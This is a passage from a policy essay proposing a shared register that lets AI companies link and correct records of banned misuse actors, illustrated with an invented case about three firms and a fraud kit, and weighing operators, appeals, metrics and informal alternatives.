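- **Overlaps:** the clusters have some activity in common, but each also has activity of its own.
- **Part of:** all the activity in one cluster belongs to the other, larger one.
- **Uses same tools:** the same program, kit or server appears in both.

Every link includes an author, evidence, a date and a confidence level (low, moderate or high). A "same as" link must also include whether it refers to a person or a team. Someone who disagrees with another company's link can't edit it, but can publish a different one.

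Software may follow a chain of "part of" links upwards, because a part of a part belongs to the whole. It may use a chain of "same as" links only to suggest that someone compare the clusters at either end, since one wrong link could otherwise join hundreds of unrelated names. It never follows chains of the other two link types. A shared technique isn't enough to justify a link of any type.

### Alder, Birch and Cedar

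In a new invented case, Alder bans 12 accounts on 2 March after their users asked its model to write fake job offers and improve a program that steals passwords. Alder groups the accounts because their users all connected through one rented server and pasted in the same long set of instructions. It assigns the cluster the code CL-4817 (codes in this example are shortened).

A job applicant lost money in February after opening one of the offers. The applicant's bank sends Alder the message, and Alder finds that one of the 12 accounts wrote it. Alder records the theft as incident IN-3358 and links it to CL-4817.

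On 9 March, Birch bans five accounts for similar fraud and issues CL-2093. The two companies privately compare payment details and find that one card paid for three accounts at Alder and two at Birch. Birch finds no sign that the card is stolen or belongs to a reseller, so it publishes a "same as" link with moderate confidence. After comparing the rest of their evidence, the companies issue a joint hypothesis, AH-7702, that one team ran both clusters. They don't claim that it was one person, because colleagues can share a card.

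A week later, a third company, Cedar, bans three accounts and issues CL-6650. Its users wrote malware and disguised the code, as Birch's users did. But Guru and colleagues found each of these techniques in about two-thirds of the banned accounts they studied, so the resemblance is very weak evidence of a link. Cedar and Birch find no card, file or server in common. Cedar notes the techniques in its own record and doesn't publish a link.

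In June, Alder learns that the rented server belongs to somebody who sells a ready-made fraud kit. Every buyer gets the same instructions and access to the server, so sharing them doesn't show that the 12 accounts belonged together. Alder's investigators re-examine the accounts and find two sets with different victims, payment methods and working hours. One set has eight accounts, including the three paid for with the shared card. The other has four, including the one used to write to the job applicant.

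Alder splits the cluster, and the records change as follows:

| Record or link | In March | In June |
|---|---|---|
| CL-4817 (Alder) | 12 accounts, grouped by server and instructions | Retired, with pointers to CL-5164 and CL-8126 |
| CL-5164 (Alder) | Didn't exist | Eight accounts, three paid for with the shared card |
| CL-8126 (Alder) | Didn't exist | Four accounts |
| CL-2093 (Birch) | Five accounts, two paid for with the shared card | Unchanged |
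| CL-6650 (Cedar) | Three accounts | Unchanged |
| IN-3358 (theft) | Linked to CL-4817 | Linked to CL-8126 |
| AH-7702 (hypothesis) | One team ran CL-4817 and CL-2093; moderate confidence | One team ran CL-5164 and CL-2093; moderate confidence |
| Birch's link from CL-2093 | Same team as CL-4817; 10 March; shared card; moderate confidence | Old link withdrawn. New link: same team as CL-5164; 4 June; shared card; moderate confidence |
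| Alder's link from CL-5164 | Didn't exist | Uses same tools as CL-8126; 2 June; fraud kit; high confidence |
| Link between CL-6650 and CL-2093 | None | None |

Suppose somebody had kept a plain alias list instead. In March, they might have put all three companies' labels on one line, because Alder's and Birch's users shared a card and Birch's and Cedar's users worked alike. Cedar's label would then have become an alias of Alder's, although nobody had compared the two companies' users.

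In June, Alder would have replaced its one label with two. The line would then list four labels as aliases of one another, making six pairs, but the evidence supports only one pair. Anyone who looked up the theft would find Birch's and Cedar's users blamed for it too. A more careful editor might have left Cedar out, but the list didn't mention the card, so the editor still couldn't have told which of Alder's two new clusters matched Birch's.

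The shared record wouldn't have prevented Alder's original mistake. For three months, the theft was linked to a cluster that supposedly belonged to the same team as Birch's users. But other companies could see that Alder had based the link on a server and a set of instructions, and a company that already knew about the kit could have objected.

### Changing a record

When a company merges two of its own clusters, it keeps the older code, turns the newer one into a pointer to it, and records the reason. It also records each account's original cluster so that it can undo the merge. Companies never merge their clusters with each other's. They use a "same as" link instead, because a link is easier to withdraw than a merge.

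To split a cluster, a company retires the old code and issues a new one for each part. When CrowdStrike divided LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA, one part kept the name, so readers have to check a report's date to know whether the name refers to the whole original group or only that part. Under the proposal, the operator also suspends every link to the old cluster until the link's author has checked it against the new clusters. A link lapses if its author doesn't check it within 14 days.

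The shared record also needs rules for counting incidents. Kumar and colleagues give a campaign one record, however many files or packages it involves. They record the disclosure of a flaw and a later attack separately only if the attack has its own source and raises its own question of harm. The proposal adopts both rules, so 500 copies of one fake job offer wouldn't count as 500 incidents.

Evidence also gets old, so each item would have an expiry date, perhaps a few weeks for an IP address and two years for a malware hash. The company would retire a cluster after two years without activity and delete personal data it no longer had a legal reason to keep. Nobody would reuse a retired cluster's code, so the code would still identify the same cluster in old reports.

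The operator logs which members have opened a record and sends them every correction. Those members have three working days to confirm receipt and start re-examining any ban that relied on the mistake. SAFE, the AI incident exchange that Nvidia and others have proposed, would also set deadlines. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that its members would have four business days to file a first confidential report and 90 days to describe what they had fixed. Four days may be reasonable for a report on a complicated failure, but a banned user could be active on another platform long before then.

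### Who can see a record, and who can challenge it

Members can see all clusters, links and hypotheses, as well as hashes of malicious files. They can't browse each other's lists of banned users, because account details stay with the company that collected them. Two companies can compare account details privately when they have a specific reason and the law allows it.

Governments can see incidents and any hypotheses about state groups or serious harm, but not users' personal data. They could also contribute, and *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that US agencies give AI companies profiles of threat actors and analysis linking attacks to particular adversaries. Under the proposal, an agency could publish a hypothesis but couldn't create a cluster or order a company to ban anyone. The operator would publish the number of requests it received from each government. SAFE's draft similarly invites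 governments as "non-controlling observers".

The public can see the code, dates, status and general type of misuse once the issuer agrees that publishing them won't harm an investigation. Neutral codes like these would suit Anthropic's five biology cases.

When a company shares a record about a banned user, it tells the user and gives them the code, unless this would seriously damage an investigation. The user can ask the operator for a review. The reviewer mustn't work for any company involved and can look at the evidence where it is stored. The user gets a summary of the accusation and can reply, but doesn't see details that would help a real fraudster avoid detection. The reviewer normally has 30 days to confirm the record, correct it or order its withdrawal.

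Someone who has never been banned could appeal too. If a fraudster used a nurse's stolen login, for example, the nurse may find out only when another service refuses to open an account. That service would have to tell the nurse that a shared record contributed to the refusal. A review can remove the record but can't guarantee the nurse an account, because each company still decides whom to accept as a customer.

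### Who should run the system

| Operator | Main advantages | Main disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum | Already has a legal agreement and the largest developers as members | Companies would oversee their own accusations, and smaller developers might not get in |
| Government centre, such as the planned AI-ISAC | Has classified intelligence and public authority | Companies may fear regulators, and officials could press for people to be listed |
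| Independent non-profit | Can include companies, researchers and user advocates on equal terms | Needs reliable funding and has no power to make companies join |

The Frontier Model Forum could probably start soonest. Amazon's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), already names the Forum as a place to share "threat patterns and indicators". The Forum has no role in mandatory incident reporting, which may make its members more willing to share information. But it would have to widen its agreement to cover ordinary fraud, and it isn't the right body to hear an appeal against one of its own members.

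A government centre could draw on the experience of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, whose *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) describes how it validates, anonymises and adds context to the reports it receives. But *AI Integrity* points out that the AI-ISAC, as the White House outlined it, would serve industries that use AI, not the companies that develop the most advanced models. Legal protection is another problem. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that a new government council for discussing threats lacks its predecessor's liability protections.

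SAFE would also be independent of any single vendor. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents it as a way to learn from incidents without focusing on blame. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", even though the draft offers companies no special legal protection. But Cybersecurity Dive noted that OpenAI and Anthropic didn't belong to the alliance behind SAFE. A register of misuse actors would be of little use without them.

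An independent non-profit seems the best long-term operator, because the operator has to judge appeals and tell large companies that they were wrong. The Forum's members could first run a trial with outside reviewers, then hand the system over to the non-profit if it worked. Members would pay fees and have to answer each other's requests for a comparison. That second requirement would avoid the drawbacks of a quota. The operator's database would attract attackers, so it should contain no account details.

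Some companies may still refuse to join. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016) examined a Dutch centre that collected data on infected computers. Banks were interested in contributing but worried about privacy and bad publicity. The evaluation suggested that governments approach the banks' leaders, since the staff who handle abuse usually can't overrule a cautious legal department. Governments may need to approach the leaders of AI companies for the same reason.

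### Measuring whether it works

The operator could publish five figures each year:

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to recognise a returning actor | Median days from the actor's first activity at a second company to a correct link | It leaves out actors nobody recognises |
| False-match rate | Share of a random sample of "same as" links that independent reviewers find to be wrong | Reviewers may lack evidence too |
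| Share of records reused | Share of clusters that help another company's investigation within a year | Companies may disagree about what counts as help |
| Time to correct a mistake | Median days until every recipient has acted on a correction | It leaves out mistakes nobody notices |
| Successful appeals | Share of appeals that change or remove a record | Many people may not know they can appeal |

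Counting the links that companies withdraw isn't enough to measure the false-match rate, because a company that never checked its links would appear to make no mistakes.

None of these figures would show what would have happened without the system. The AbuseHUB evaluation said that abuse policies rested on "common sense and anecdotal evidence", and recommended experiments. The operator could release a randomly chosen half of its new records immediately and the rest after 30 days, then compare how quickly other companies recognised the actors in each group. Delaying a warning could let someone commit more crimes, so the trial should include only minor abuse such as spam.

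It might also take a long time. If members issued 400 suitable records a year and 5% of the actors turned up at another member, each year would produce only 20 cases to compare, ten in each group. With one year's cases, the operator could detect a very large difference but probably not a modest one.

### Could analysts just call each other?

Investigators at a few large companies could do much of this by phone. OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan campaign needed no shared record, and security analysts already ask trusted colleagues such questions. The Frontier Model Forum has only six members, so each company's investigators could easily know someone at the other five.

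A call can also be better than a record. Alder's investigator can explain why the shared server looks odd, answer questions and share a hunch that lawyers would remove from a written report. A call also avoids creating a central database that someone could steal or misuse, and nobody has to fill in a form while the fraudster opens another account. The failure of MITRE's numbering scheme for malware outbreaks is another reason not to build a register that companies don't need.

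Informal contact may therefore work just as well for recognising an actor within this small group. It becomes harder as more companies take part, since 30 companies would make 435 pairs and a new developer wouldn't know whom to call. Informal contact also does little to help a person who is wrongly accused. When Alder split its cluster in June, it could send the correction to everyone who had opened the record. If the companies had shared the information by phone, correcting it would have depended on people remembering whom they had told.

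The companies could find out how much of a shared record they need before they build anything. For six months, investigators could log every call about a misuse actor, with the date, a random case code, the companies involved and the result. The log would show how quickly informal contact works and how often it fails. If companies already recognised most returning actors within a day or two, a full register could hardly improve on that, and they might need only the codes, the log and a reliable way to correct mistakes.
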